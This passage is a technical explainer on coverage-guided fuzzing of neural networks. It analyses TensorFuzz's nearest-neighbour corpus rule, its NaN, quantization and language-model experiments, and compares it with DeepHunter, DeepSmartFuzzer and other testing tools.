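| Mutant 3 | (1.9, 2.4, 0.3) | 1.12 | keep | B |

The network still labels mutant 2 correctly, so it is not an error, but it is useful as a starting point, like "bood" in the search for "bad!". Mutant 3 lies 2.54 from the seed. TensorFuzz reaches it in two smaller steps, while a fuzzer that always started from the seed would need to cover that distance with a single mutation. If the objective function looks for changed labels, TensorFuzz reports mutant 3 as a failure and also adds it to the corpus.

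TensorFuzz would also keep a mutant with logits (5.1, 0.2, −0.1), which lies 1.36 from the seed, even though it raises the network's confidence in A. The rule spreads the search in all directions, some of which lead to errors.

Suppose that the tester can see only probabilities. The seed's are about (0.94, 0.05, 0.02) and mutant 2's are (0.70, 0.26, 0.05). These are 0.32 apart, so with $L$ still at 1 the fuzzer would drop mutant 2. It would also drop mutant 3, which is 0.79 from the seed. Two lists of probabilities can never be more than $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, so $L$ has to be smaller. Setting it to 0.2 restores all three decisions in the table.

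A smaller $L$ only partly solves the problem, because softmax squeezes confident predictions together. The logits (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) are 10 apart, but their probabilities are only about 0.0001 apart. The tester can undo most of this by taking the logarithms of each list of probabilities and subtracting their average, which gives the logits minus their own average. The distances in the earlier example become 0.24, 1.44 and 1.10, and $L$ can go back to 1. This works only if the model reports its probabilities to enough decimal places.

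The rule stops working when the tester sees only labels. If the labels are written as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), any two are either identical or 1.41 apart. So with $L$ at 1, the corpus gains at most one entry for each class missing from the starting seeds. Mutant 2 has the same label as the seed, so the fuzzer drops it and loses the intermediate step towards B.

### What L controls

Coverage can guide the search only if $L$ is neither close to zero nor very large. If $L$ is close to zero, almost every mutant enters the corpus. The chooser prefers new seeds, so the search drifts at random from one mutant to the next. If $L$ is very large, nothing enters the corpus, so every mutant comes from a starting seed and the fuzzer is doing random search.

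A packing argument shows how large the corpus can get. Assume that the nearest-neighbour search is exact, so that all kept vectors are more than $L$ apart. Draw a ball of radius $L/2$ around each one. None of these balls overlap. If all the vectors lie within a distance $R$ of some centre, the small balls fit inside a ball of radius $R + L/2$. The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions is proportional to the $d$-th power of its radius, so the number of kept vectors $N$ satisfies

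$$N \le \left(\frac{R + L/2}{L/2}\right)^d = \left(1 + \frac{2R}{L}\right)^d$$

For ten logits, with $R = 10$ and $L = 1$, the limit is $21^{10}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$. The limit falls to $2.6 \times 10^{10}$ when $L = 2$ and to about ten million when $L = 5$.

This is an upper limit, and the real number could be far lower. A similar argument gives a lower limit for a full corpus, meaning one the fuzzer can no longer add to. Every vector in the large ball must then lie within $L$ of a kept one, so balls of radius $L$ around the kept vectors cover the large ball. That takes at least $(R/L)^d$ of them, or ten billion in the example. The lower limit assumes that mutants can produce every vector in the large ball, but a real network may produce only a small part of them.

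TensorFuzz has no useful coverage percentage because nobody knows how much of the activation space inputs can reach. Neuron coverage can reach 100% because a network has a known number of neurons. Odena and Goodfellow instead plot the size of the corpus over time. They wanted a criterion that is hard to exhaust, but for the same reason it doesn't clearly show when testing is complete.

Choosing $L$ is therefore a trade-off between guidance and corpus size. A small $L$ preserves small steps, but each extra entry uses memory and slows the neighbour search. Under the exponential chooser, most entries in a large corpus would also get almost no further mutations.

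A value of $L$ that suits one network may not suit another. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten doesn't change any predicted label, but it makes every distance between logits ten times as large. Odena and Goodfellow give no method for setting $L$, so the user has to try different values for each network and each choice of layer.

### What approximate search changes

An exact nearest-neighbour search compares each mutant with every vector in the corpus, so it takes longer as the corpus grows. TensorFuzz instead uses FLANN, an open-source library that finds approximate nearest neighbours faster but may not return the closest vector.

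This error can only overestimate the distance to the nearest neighbour, because every vector in the corpus is at least as far away as the true nearest one. Given the same corpus, TensorFuzz therefore keeps every mutant that an exact search would keep, and may also keep some that an exact search would drop. Suppose mutant 1 in the example arrives last, and FLANN misses the seed and returns mutant 2. Mutant 2 is 1.21 away, so TensorFuzz adds mutant 1 to the corpus even though the seed is only 0.24 away. Because the corpus can contain such near-duplicates, the packing limit no longer holds strictly.

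Odena and Goodfellow also suggest an alternative that they did not test. TensorFuzz only has to check whether any earlier vector lies within $L$ of the new one, not find the nearest. A distance-sensitive Bloom filter, a compact data structure for this check, might be faster. It would sometimes treat a new vector as old, which is probably more harmful than treating an old vector as new. An extra near-duplicate wastes a few mutations, but a wrongly dropped mutant might have been the only step towards an error.

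The network can also cause duplicates. Some graphs include random operations, and graphics processors may give slightly different results each time they sum a long list of numbers. If an input produces different coverage on a second run, TensorFuzz stores it twice. Rounding differences will rarely exceed a sensible $L$, but differences from random operations might.

### Is TensorFuzz a black-box tool?

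The literature disagrees on this. Wang and colleagues call TensorFuzz the first black-box method for testing a single model, and describe it as using the network's outputs as coverage. Vekariya and colleagues group it with white-box tools that need full access to the architecture. Either description can be right, because the answer depends on what the user puts in the coverage array:

| Coverage array | Access needed |
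|---|---|
| Probabilities | Black-box |
| Logits | Black-box if the model returns them, otherwise grey-box |
| Layer before the logits | Grey-box |
| All activations | White-box, though without weights or gradients |

Vekariya and colleagues define coverage criteria based on logits or late-layer vectors as grey-box. By that definition, TensorFuzz is grey-box in the configurations that Odena and Goodfellow recommend. One of their experiments also took its coverage from a language model's hidden state rather than its outputs.

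Wang and colleagues also write that black-box methods cannot measure coverage. This is true of neuron coverage, but a tester can calculate distances between lists of probabilities without seeing inside the model.

The metadata array can also require access. Anyone who can query two models can compare their labels, but finding a NaN in a loss function, the formula that scores errors during training, requires running that function. TensorFuzz is best described as a grey-box tool that can also work as a black-box one when the model returns a probability for every class and the objective needs only those probabilities.

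### Black-box testing before TensorFuzz

Black-box testing of single models predates TensorFuzz, even if TensorFuzz was the first such tester to use coverage. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested image classifiers using only the labels the networks output. Their method searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its label.

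The search uses features of the image to choose which pixels to change. SIFT, an image-processing algorithm that uses no neural network, marks areas that are lighter or darker than their surroundings and gives each of these keypoints a position, a size and a strength. The search is a game between two players, who cooperate in the experiments. One player picks a keypoint, and the other picks a pixel near it and sets it to its highest or lowest value. They take turns until the label changes or the image has moved too far from the original. The reward is one divided by the distance from the original, so it is ten times larger for changing the label with two altered values than with twenty.

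Monte Carlo tree search chooses the moves. It builds a tree of possible move sequences and repeats four steps:

1. Follow the tree down to a promising position, while sometimes trying neglected branches.
2. Add the possible next moves to the tree.
3. From each new position, play the game to the end with random moves.
4. Add the reward to every position on the path back to the start.

Like TensorFuzz's corpus, the tree stores partial results for the search to extend. But Wicker and colleagues' search values a position by the outcomes of the games that passed through it, whereas TensorFuzz can keep a mutant before any error occurs. Each tree also starts from a single image, while TensorFuzz compares a mutant with the whole corpus.

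With a limit of one minute per image, the search changed an average of 14.1 of the 784 values in an MNIST image and 9 of the 3,072 values in an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures. Wicker and colleagues compare this with 8.5 and 5.8 for a white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, figures taken from the attack's own paper. The CIFAR-10 comparison is unclear because the 5.8 counts pixels, each of which has three colour values, so the attack could have changed anywhere from 5.8 to 17.4 values on average.

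Wicker and colleagues also tested the network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights in dashboard photographs. Changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 values in an image was enough to alter the label, and the search took about 0.3 seconds per image. In a second test, they took 500 images that the network did not classify as green and got it to classify all of them as green by changing an average of 3.23 values per image.

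In theory, their method can also prove that no small change alters the label. If the network's confidence can only change gradually with the input, it is enough to check a fine grid of changes, and a complete search of the game covers that grid. But even for an MNIST-sized image, the game has roughly $1000^{20}$, or $10^{60}$, states. In practice the search has to stop long before it finishes, so failing to find an error doesn't prove that the network is safe.

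## TensorFuzz: what its experiments found

In 2018, Odena and Goodfellow used TensorFuzz to look for three kinds of error and compared it each time with a random search that ignored coverage:

| Model | Error | TensorFuzz | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier with an unsafe loss | NaN | 10 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |
| Digit classifier and its 16-bit copy | Different labels | About 70% of seeds | None |
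| Character-level language model | Ten banned words | 6 words in 24 hours | 1 word in 24 hours |
| The same language model | Repeated words | Found | Found |

TensorFuzz did better in three of the four comparisons. All the models were small, and it is less certain that coverage made the difference.

### A NaN planted in the loss

For the NaN experiment, Odena and Goodfellow trained a fully connected network on MNIST for 35,000 steps of 100 images each, reaching 98% validation accuracy. They deliberately gave it a badly written cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy measures how little probability the network gave to the right class:

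$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i y_i \log p_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. In exact arithmetic, softmax never outputs zero, so its logarithm is always finite. But the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so $e^{-110}$ rounds to zero. Logits of (110, 0, 0) therefore give probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If the first class is the right one, the sum contains 0 × (−∞), which is NaN.

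A well-written loss calculates the logarithms directly from the logits:

$$\log p_i = z_i - m - \log \sum_j e^{z_j - m}$$

where $m$ is the largest logit. In the example this gives 0, −110 and −110, and the loss is zero. Odena and Goodfellow don't print their faulty version, but taking the logarithm after softmax is a common form of the mistake.

No MNIST image triggered the error. The fuzzer started each of its ten runs from a random MNIST image and triggered the error every time. Random search failed to trigger it in any of ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

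The nearest-neighbour rule may suit this fault unusually well. This kind of NaN occurs only when one logit is about 100 higher than another. If the fuzzer tracks logits, it keeps mutants even if all they do is make the network more confident, so over many generations the corpus can spread towards the extreme values that break the loss. The rule would not help in this way to find a division that fails only when two ordinary activations cancel out.

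Because Odena and Goodfellow planted the fault, the experiment shows that TensorFuzz can trigger such an error, but not how often trained models contain one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects*, classed a defect in a test network from the TensorFuzz repository as needing no repair because it was planted deliberately. Odena and Goodfellow warn that NaNs could make important systems behave dangerously, but their planted fault was in the loss calculation, which a deployed classifier normally doesn't need. A NaN there would spoil training or evaluation but would not change the predicted label.

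### What ten failed searches show

Random search drew a million samples in total without finding a NaN. Suppose each sample had the same independent chance $q$ of triggering one. The chance of a million misses in a row is then

$$(1-q)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1{,}000{,}000\,q}$$

The probability that all ten runs fail drops below 5% once $q$ exceeds about three in a million, so the result is good evidence against a higher rate. But it is compatible with a rate of two in a million. At that rate, a run of 100,000 samples would succeed 18% of the time, and a run of two million 98% of the time. The ten failures therefore suggest that random search rarely finds the error within 100,000 samples, but they don't show that it can't find it.

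The twenty runs show that the two methods differ. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the runs, the chance of all ten going to TensorFuzz would have been about 1 in 185,000. The size of the advantage is harder to state, because Odena and Goodfellow say the fuzzer found NaNs "quickly" but don't give the number of mutants it needed. All the runs also tested the same classifier, so repeating them gives no evidence about other networks.

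### Why gradients do not obviously help

Gradient search needs a number that improves as the search gets closer to an error, and a model's output doesn't provide one for NaNs. A loss of 2.3 is no closer to being a NaN than a loss of 0.1, and a check that returns 1 for a NaN and 0 otherwise stays at 0 until a NaN occurs. Odena and Goodfellow conclude that gradient search might not help find NaNs.

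Yan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Numerical Bugs in Deep Learning via Gradient Back-Propagation*, avoided this by measuring the distance to a failure earlier in the calculation. Their tool, GRIST, looks for operations that fail on certain inputs. A logarithm fails when its input reaches zero, so the distance is the input's value. An exponential overflows when its input passes about 88, so the distance is the gap between the input and that limit. GRIST computes the gradient of this distance, moves each pixel by a fixed step in the direction that shortens it, and repeats. It can also change other outside values, such as the random numbers that set a network's initial weights.

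With up to 30 minutes per attempt, GRIST exposed 78 of 79 numerical bugs in 63 programs, one of which came from TensorFuzz. Running the programs on their usual data exposed 45. So a gradient can guide a search for NaNs if the tester can see inside the model and knows which operations are risky, whereas TensorFuzz only needs to detect a NaN when one appears.

Li and colleagues then improved on GRIST by starting the gradient search from random inputs and weights. Their method triggered a failure in all 790 runs, ten for each of the 79 bugs, while GRIST missed 24. Random sampling alone missed only 30. This appears to conflict with Odena and Goodfellow's view that random search is too inefficient for some numerical errors, but the two tests differ greatly. Li and colleagues sampled both weights and inputs from their whole permitted ranges, while TensorFuzz had to work with one trained network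 whose weights were fixed.

In a harder task, Li and colleagues looked for a training example that would produce weights on which the network later fails. Gradients had limits here too. They had trouble with four bugs in networks where gradient search is difficult, for example because softmax and similar operations provide little or no gradient information.

### Disagreements with a 16-bit copy

Developers often quantize a network, storing its numbers in fewer bits so that it runs faster or fits on a phone, and testers want to know whether this has changed any answers. Odena and Goodfellow trained another MNIST classifier in 32-bit arithmetic, without a planted fault, and cut all its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions gave matching labels on all 10,000 test images.

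The fuzzer then searched within an L-infinity radius of 0.4 around individual test images, using only the 32-bit model's activations as coverage. It found a disagreement for about 70% of the images tried, while random search found none with the same number of mutations. The paper plots ten fuzzing runs, so the 70% probably means seven out of ten, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%.

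Rounding to 16 bits can change a model's label when its top two logits are nearly equal. In the standard 16-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. Suppose the 32-bit model gives an image a logit of 10.003 for "9" and 10.001 for "4", so it labels the image 9. Both logits become 10 in 16 bits, and a program that breaks ties in favour of the lower class returns 4. Rounding in earlier layers can make the difference between the two versions larger, but most disagreements will occur on images where the original model's top two logits were already close.

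The fuzzer has therefore found images near the border between two classes, which is less serious than finding a region where quantization changes a confident answer. Odena and Goodfellow correctly say that these are real errors that could have occurred in use, but the 10,000 matching labels suggest that such images are rare among ordinary digits. By the same calculation as for the NaNs, the rate is probably below three in 10,000.

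Random search was also a weak baseline in this experiment. Unlike a NaN, a near-tie has an obvious measure of distance, the gap between the two highest logits, which a white-box tester could use gradients to shrink. The result shows that TensorFuzz can find disagreements without gradients, but not that it finds them faster than a gradient-based method. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a later rival, reported capturing four times as many quantization defects as TensorFuzz on MobileNet, a larger image classifier.

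### How generous a radius of 0.4 is

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a fuzzer with a radius of 0.4 can change every pixel by up to 0.4. It can raise the black background to 0.4 and lower the white strokes to 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast. With a radius of 0.5, it could turn any image a uniform grey.

Odena and Goodfellow chose to stay near the seeds because they expected nearly all such images to keep an unambiguous class. For MNIST this is more reasonable than you might expect from the radius. A pixel that started black can't rise above 0.4, and one that started white can't fall below 0.6, so turning every pixel above 0.5 white and the rest black restores the digit, except for originally grey pixels along its edges. The noisy image keeps most of the information, though a person may find it harder to read.

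The same bound would be far too loose for photographs, which depend on intermediate shades. Two neighbouring areas with values of 0.4 and 0.6 could swap values without exceeding it. Even on MNIST, the mutants contain random speckle that a scanner would be unlikely to produce, so the 70% success rate within the radius does not estimate how often a user would see a disagreement.

### Banned words from a language model

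The third model was a small language model trained on Tiny Shakespeare, a collection of Shakespeare's text. It was a two-layer LSTM network that processed text one character at a time and carried a vector called the hidden state from each character to the next. A user supplies an opening, called the priming string, and the model continues it.

Odena and Goodfellow looked for continuations that repeated a word too many times in a row or contained one of ten banned words. They mutated the priming string and used the hidden state at its end as coverage. They reset the random number generator to the same seed before each continuation, so the same priming string always produced the same text and failures were easy to reproduce.

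TensorFuzz and random search each ran for 24 hours. TensorFuzz found inputs that made the model produce six of the banned words, while random search found inputs for only one. Both also found repeated words, which may be common enough in this model's output to find without guidance.

Running both for the same time is stricter than giving both the same number of mutants, because the time TensorFuzz spends on coverage checks counts against it. But each method was run only once. If the seven finds had fallen at random among the ten words for each method, TensorFuzz would have had six or more of them about 3% of the time. That figure assumes the words are independent, but one unusual family of openings could easily produce several finds. The result is encouraging, but a second pair of runs might have come out quite differently.

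### Coverage or accumulation?

Unlike a simple random search, TensorFuzz mutates earlier mutants, so changes accumulate, and it uses coverage to decide which mutants to keep. Odena and Goodfellow attribute its advantage to coverage guidance, but they don't say whether their random search also mutated its earlier mutants. If it always mutated the original inputs, much of TensorFuzz's advantage could have come from accumulated changes alone.

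For images, mutating earlier mutants lets the fuzzer move farther from the seed. If each mutation adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all 784 pixels, a first-generation mutant lies about 2.8 from its seed, and a 25th-generation mutant would lie about 14 away if no pixel hit a limit. A search confined to the first generation would hardly ever reach that distance, however many samples it took. This advantage remains under the L-infinity bound, which limits each pixel's change to 0.4. A single mutation changes a pixel by more than 0.4 about once in 16,000 cases, but after 16 generations nearly a third of the pixels would exceed that limit if the fuzzer didn't enforce it.

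The restriction would be even tighter for text, where each mutation inserts, deletes or replaces one character. With a 20-character opening and a 65-character vocabulary, there are 20 possible deletions, 21 × 65 = 1,365 insertions and 20 × 64 = 1,280 replacements, so one mutation can produce at most 2,665 different strings. The same string always gives the same continuation, so a search that kept returning to one opening would run out of new strings to try early in the 24 hours.

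A fairer control would run the TensorFuzz loop unchanged but keep mutants at random, at the same rate as the real fuzzer. If it found as many errors, coverage guidance would not explain TensorFuzz's advantage over random search. This could happen because TensorFuzz's seed chooser favours the newest entries so strongly that the search already resembles a random walk. The 2018 experiments do show that the whole tool beats the random search used as a baseline, which is enough for someone choosing between the two.

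### Broken losses in public code

The 2019 conference version partly addresses the complaint about planted faults. Odena and colleagues used TensorFuzz to find broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories and to improve TensorFlow's performance.

The TensorFuzz experiments combined coverage-guided fuzzing with property-based testing, in which the tester states a general rule instead of an expected output for each input. For a function that reverses a list, the rule might be that reversing twice returns the original list. For a loss function, it might be that finite logits and a valid label always give a finite loss.

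Programmers often speed up code by rewriting it, and property-based testing can help them check the new version. They can specify that it must give the same results as the old one, within rounding error, and have the tool search for an input that violates this property.

Yan and colleagues' results confirm that numerical faults are common enough in public code to be worth looking for. Of the bugs that GRIST exposed, 56 were previously unknown; developers confirmed eight and fixed three. In one program, the programmer had tried to prevent a logarithm of zero by adding $10^{-10}$ to its input. Near 1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about $10^{-7}$ apart, so the addition was lost to rounding and the program could still produce a NaN.

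A safer remedy is to give programmers a loss function that already does the calculation correctly. *BugZoo*, part of the documentation for TorchLean, a neural network library in the Lean proof language, cites TensorFuzz's broken losses as a reason to do this. TorchLean's cross-entropy function computes log-probabilities directly from logits, though it can't repair an unsafe loss a programmer has written by hand.

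### What became of the library

The code that Odena and Goodfellow released includes examples for numerical errors, broken losses and quantized models, and a folder of bugs found. They introduce it as a prototype and say the ultimate goal is for people to test real software with it. The last change was in September 2018, nearly nine months before the conference paper appeared. Ecosyste.ms lists the repository as archived, and therefore read-only, with eight open issues.

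Coverage-guided fuzzing has since found many bugs in machine-learning software by testing libraries instead of trained models. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) describes FlashFuzz, which ran for eight hours on each function it tested in PyTorch and TensorFlow. FlashFuzz found 42 new bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow, and developers fixed eight of them.

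## DeepHunter: meaning-preserving mutations and seed selection

Within two months of TensorFuzz's release, Xiaofei Xie of Nanyang Technological University and his colleagues described another fuzzer, DeepHunter. It keeps the fuzzing loop but measures coverage neuron by neuron, using neuron coverage and four of DeepGauge's criteria. It also mutates images with changes such as blurring and rotation, whereas TensorFuzz only adds white noise. A fuller version of the paper appeared in July 2019 at ISSTA, a software-testing conference, and a short paper on the tool followed later that year.

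Like AFL, DeepHunter saves an input that causes an error but leaves it out of the corpus. It adds a mutant to the corpus if the network labels it correctly and it increases coverage. Xie and colleagues suggest that developers also rerun these mutants after updating a model, to check that the update hasn't broken anything.

### Mutations that should keep the label

DeepHunter's mutations are metamorphic, meaning that the tester knows how the correct label should change even without knowing the label itself. Here the label should stay the same, so a seed $x$ and its mutant $x'$ must satisfy $O(x') = O(x)$, where $O$ gives the true label. DeepHunter starts from seeds that the network $F$ classifies correctly and reports an error when $F(x') \neq F(x)$.

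DeepHunter has eight kinds of mutation. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four are affine transformations, which move pixels around (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation). Over successive mutations of an image, DeepHunter can change pixel values any number of times but can apply at most one affine transformation, because Xie and colleagues found that repeated affine transformations tend to produce invalid images. For example, six rotations of 30 degrees would turn a 6 into a 9.

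A further rule limits the pixel-value changes. If a mutation alters only a few pixels, it may alter them by any amount, and if it alters many, each may move only a little:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \begin{cases} 255 & \text{if fewer than } \alpha \times \text{size}(x) \text{ pixels differ} \\ \beta \times 255 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Huawei (2019) wrote its own version of the fuzzer for its MindSpore framework, with $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.2$. At these settings, a mutation of a 784-pixel MNIST image may change up to 15 pixels by any amount, or all of them by up to 51 on the 0–255 scale. A single black pixel can therefore turn white, which a plain L-infinity bound of 51 would forbid.

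However, Huawei's code swaps the two limits. It accepts any change when more than 2% of the pixels differ, and enforces the limit of 51 when fewer do. The check therefore accepts the heavily altered images that it should reject.

### Why the limit needs a reference image

An MNIST image of a 1 might be a white stroke two pixels wide and twenty tall on a black background. Moving the stroke two pixels to the right turns 40 white pixels black and 40 black pixels white. All 80 pixels change by 255, but only 15 may change freely. Measured against the original, the shifted image therefore breaks the rule, even though it still plainly shows a 1.

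DeepHunter avoids this by measuring later changes from a reference image that has undergone the same shift. Suppose that the fuzzer now brightens the shifted image by 30, and then by 30 again:

| Image | Largest change from the original | Largest change from the reference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted two pixels | 255 | 0 | allow |
| Brightened by 30 | 255 | 30 | allow |
| Brightened by 30 again | 255 | 60 | reject |

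The reference stays the same from one generation to the next, so small changes can't add up to a large one unnoticed. But this check doesn't limit the shift itself, so the tester has to restrict shifts and rotations separately by allowing only small distances and angles.

### How valid the mutants are

Xie and colleagues wrote in their summary for the ISSTA programme that 98% of mutants were valid. In the published abstract they say "up to" 98%, so the share was lower in some settings.

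Even if 98% of mutants keep the seed's meaning, many reported errors can be false, because the network is likely to label a mutant differently when its meaning has changed. Suppose a fuzzer makes 10,000 mutants, of which 200 no longer show what the seed showed, and the network changes its label on all 200. If it also mislabels 300 of the 9,800 valid mutants, the fuzzer reports 500 errors, and 40% of them are false.

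*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) compared several test generators using automated checks and human judges. All of them could produce valid images, but they did not always preserve the true label. For example, a generated image can show a valid digit that is different from the one in its seed.

Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, asked whether the errors such fuzzers find resemble the data the network was trained for. He applied eight mutations from the same two families to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and scored how unusual each result was compared with the training data. He counted an image as out of distribution if its score exceeded that of 99% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, this threshold excluded 55% of the 24,646 errors found with neuron coverage, but only 10% of the 3,656 found with k-multisection coverage.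 On MNIST, it excluded 13% and 8%, respectively.

These figures don't contradict the 98%, because a very bright photograph of a frog may be unlike anything in the training set and still obviously show a frog. A tester may well want to know that the network misclassifies it. But the figures do show that the number of errors a fuzzer reports can be a poor guide to how many matter in ordinary use. In Berend's experiment on CIFAR-10, one criterion produced nearly seven times as many errors as another, but only about three times as many after filtering.

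### Choosing seeds by how often they have been used

TensorFuzz favours the newest seeds. DeepHunter's own rule favours seeds that it has mutated least. If $f(s)$ is the number of times the fuzzer has already picked seed $s$, then

$$P(s) = \begin{cases} 1 - f(s)/\gamma & \text{if } f(s) < (1 - p_{\min})\,\gamma \\ p_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\gamma$ controls how fast a seed loses priority, and $p_{\min}$ keeps old seeds from dropping out altogether. With $\gamma = 20$ and $p_{\min} = 0.2$, three seeds would compare like this:

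| Times already picked | $P(s)$ | Share of picks among the three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 30 | 0.2 | 12% |

The values of $P$ don't add up to one, so the last column treats them as weights. The fuzzer chooses seeds in proportion to these weights if it goes through the corpus in order and accepts each seed with probability $P(s)$.

The 2018 version also groups the inputs in its corpus into batches, so a single pass through the network tests many mutants, as in TensorFuzz.

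### What the experiments found

The 2018 experiments covered seven networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the ISSTA paper, Xie and colleagues compared five coverage criteria and four ways of choosing seeds. They compared DeepHunter with TensorFuzz and with DeepTest, a tool for testing driving networks that also transforms images and uses neuron coverage. They concluded that choosing diverse seeds matters more than choosing recent ones, both for raising coverage and for finding defects.

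DeepHunter also searched for inputs on which a network and its quantized copy disagree. The criteria that reward activations outside the training range worked best for this. The programme summary reports a fourfold lead over TensorFuzz on MobileNet, but the published abstract omits that figure and calls DeepHunter "useful" for the purpose.

The tool paper gives the clearest numbers. Xie and colleagues started from 500 correctly classified test images and ran 2,000 iterations on LeNet-4, which at 0.24 seconds each takes about eight minutes. They used neuron coverage and changed only the seed chooser, with one unguided run for comparison:

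| Seed chooser | Coverage guidance | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter, least-used first | Neuron coverage | 2,096 |
| Uniform random | Neuron coverage | 2,030 |
| TensorFuzz's | Neuron coverage | 680 |
| DeepTest's | Neuron coverage | 677 |
| – | None | 390 |

DeepHunter's rule found about three times as many errors as the rules that favour recent seeds, but only 3% more than picking seeds at random. The small gain over random choice is unsurprising, since 2,000 picks over at least 500 seeds average no more than four per seed. If $\gamma$ was 20, the average seed's $P$ had fallen only to about 0.8 by the end, so the rule was still close to uniform. The practical lesson from this experiment is to spread the effort over all the seeds, which random choice does almost as well as DeepHunter's rule.

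Vekariya and colleagues later saw the same contrast on four datasets, where 65% of seeds led to an error under DeepHunter's rule and 7% under TensorFuzz's.

### Where the margin comes from

The threefold margin comes from seed selection alone, because every row of the table uses DeepHunter's mutations and all the guided runs share one coverage criterion. The comparison probably puts TensorFuzz's seed selection in an unfavourable setting.

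Under neuron coverage, a mutant joins the corpus only if it activates a neuron that no earlier input activated. LeNet-4 has only 148 neurons, so at most 148 mutants can join the 500 original images, and the corpus soon stops growing. The reservoir rule makes five sixths of its picks from the five newest seeds, so from then on it mostly picks the same five images. TensorFuzz's distance rule can keep adding seeds for much longer.

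The effect of coverage is harder to explain. With the frequency-based chooser, all five coverage criteria found more errors than the unguided run, which found 390. Neuron coverage found 2,096, the criterion based on each layer's most active neurons found 2,032, the two corner-region criteria found 1,858 and 1,743, and k-multisection coverage found 1,124. Taken at face value, guidance multiplied the number of errors found by roughly three to five.

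But under neuron coverage the original images always make up at least 77% of the corpus, so a uniform chooser picks them at least that often. If these picks produced errors at the unguided rate, they would account for fewer than 390 of the 2,030. The few mutants in the corpus would then have to produce more than 1,600 errors from at most 457 picks, about 18 times the unguided rate. This is possible, since a mutant that is already partly blurred and darkened may need only one more change to fail. The unguided mode may also differ in some other way, and Xie and colleagues don't say whether it puts its mutants back into the corpus. If it doesn't, the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of coverage from that of accumulated changes, a problem that TensorFuzz's comparison with random search may share.

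Higher coverage also didn't always mean more errors found. The unguided run had higher k-multisection coverage than runs using TensorFuzz's and DeepTest's seed selection strategies on both LeNet-4 and a CIFAR-10 network, but it found the fewest errors on LeNet-4. The two comparisons use different guidance criteria, so the contrast is only suggestive.

None of these runs changes only the mutations, so they don't measure how much the mutations contribute to DeepHunter's lead over the complete TensorFuzz. The best available hint comes from a third fuzzer.

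### DeepSmartFuzzer: searching for the mutations

DeepHunter and TensorFuzz both pick their mutations at random. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) uses Monte Carlo tree search to pick mutations that raise coverage, and it works with any coverage criterion. Wicker and colleagues had earlier used the same search to find small changes that alter a label.

It divides each image into a grid of nine regions. One player in the game picks a region and the other picks a change to make there, in contrast, brightness or blur. The same moves apply to a whole batch of images, and the reward is the coverage that the batch would add to the test set. To decide which branch of the tree to explore, the search gives each move the score

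$$v + e\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $v$ is the average reward after that move, $n$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is how often the search has visited the position before it, and $e$ sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose that $e$ is 0.2 and the search has visited a position five times. A move tried four times with an average reward of 0.3 scores 0.43, while a move tried once with a reward of 0.2 scores 0.45. The search tries the neglected move next, although it has done worse so far.

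After 25 rounds, the search commits to the best move and continues from there, up to eight levels down. It then puts the whole of the best batch it has seen into the test set, including any images that added nothing, because checking them one by one would take longer.

Demir and colleagues compared DeepSmartFuzzer with DeepHunter and TensorFuzz on three LeNet models and a CIFAR-10 network, aiming for about 1,000 new inputs per run and averaging three runs. They used TensorFuzz's released code but wrote their own version of DeepHunter because they could not obtain the original. DeepSmartFuzzer raised coverage more than DeepHunter in 17 of 20 combinations of network and criterion and tied with it in two. In the remaining one, boundary coverage on LeNet-4, DeepHunter raised it more (13.2 percentage points against 11.5). Most of the gaps were small. On LeNet-5, for instance, k-multisection coverage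 rose by 1.99 points with DeepSmartFuzzer, 1.77 with DeepHunter and 0.75 with TensorFuzz.

The large gaps appeared under TensorFuzz's own criterion, measured here by the number of new activation vectors:

| Network | TensorFuzz | DeepHunter | DeepSmartFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 0.3 | 29.0 | 204.7 |
| LeNet-4 | 0 | 20.0 | 64.3 |
| LeNet-5 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 0 | 16.0 | 42.3 |

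DeepHunter and TensorFuzz both mutate at random, yet DeepHunter found at least 14 times as many new vectors when both used the same criterion, which hints that the kind of mutation matters. Blurring and brightening a whole image probably move the activations much farther than white noise does. The high threshold for counting a vector as new also widened the gap, because it puts a fuzzer that advances in small steps at a disadvantage. Demir and colleagues found the original setting so low that every little mutation counted as new, so they tuned it for each network, raising it to values between $3^2$ on the CIFAR-10 network and $30^2$ on LeNet-1.

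In the 2020 workshop version, Demir and colleagues report that DeepSmartFuzzer's advantage is statistically significant, with p below 0.001 against TensorFuzz and 0.007 against DeepHunter. The test treats all 60 runs as one sample, although some results are in percentage points and others are counts of vectors. If they pooled the raw numbers, TensorFuzz's criterion alone accounts for about 96% of DeepSmartFuzzer's average lead over DeepHunter.

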